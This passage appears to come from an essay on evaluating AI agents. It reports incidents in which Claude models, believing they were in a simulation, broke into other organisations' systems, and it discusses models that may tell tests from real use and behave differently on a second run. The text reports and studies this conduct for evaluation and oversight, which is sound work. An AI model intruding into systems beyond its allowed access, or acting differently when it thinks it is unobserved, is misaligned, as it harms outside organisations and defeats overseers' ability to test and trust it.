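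Researchers also shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the agent described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

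More realistic simulations should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated deployments that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. But later models may be able to tell them apart.

For the database migration, the owner can avoid part of the problem by having the agent run the migration only once, on a copy. The owner reviews the result, and a program then applies exactly those changes to the live database, so the agent has no chance to behave differently on a second run. If customers have changed their records in the meantime, the program has to check for conflicts. The owner would also still need a forecast of the emails and failed orders.
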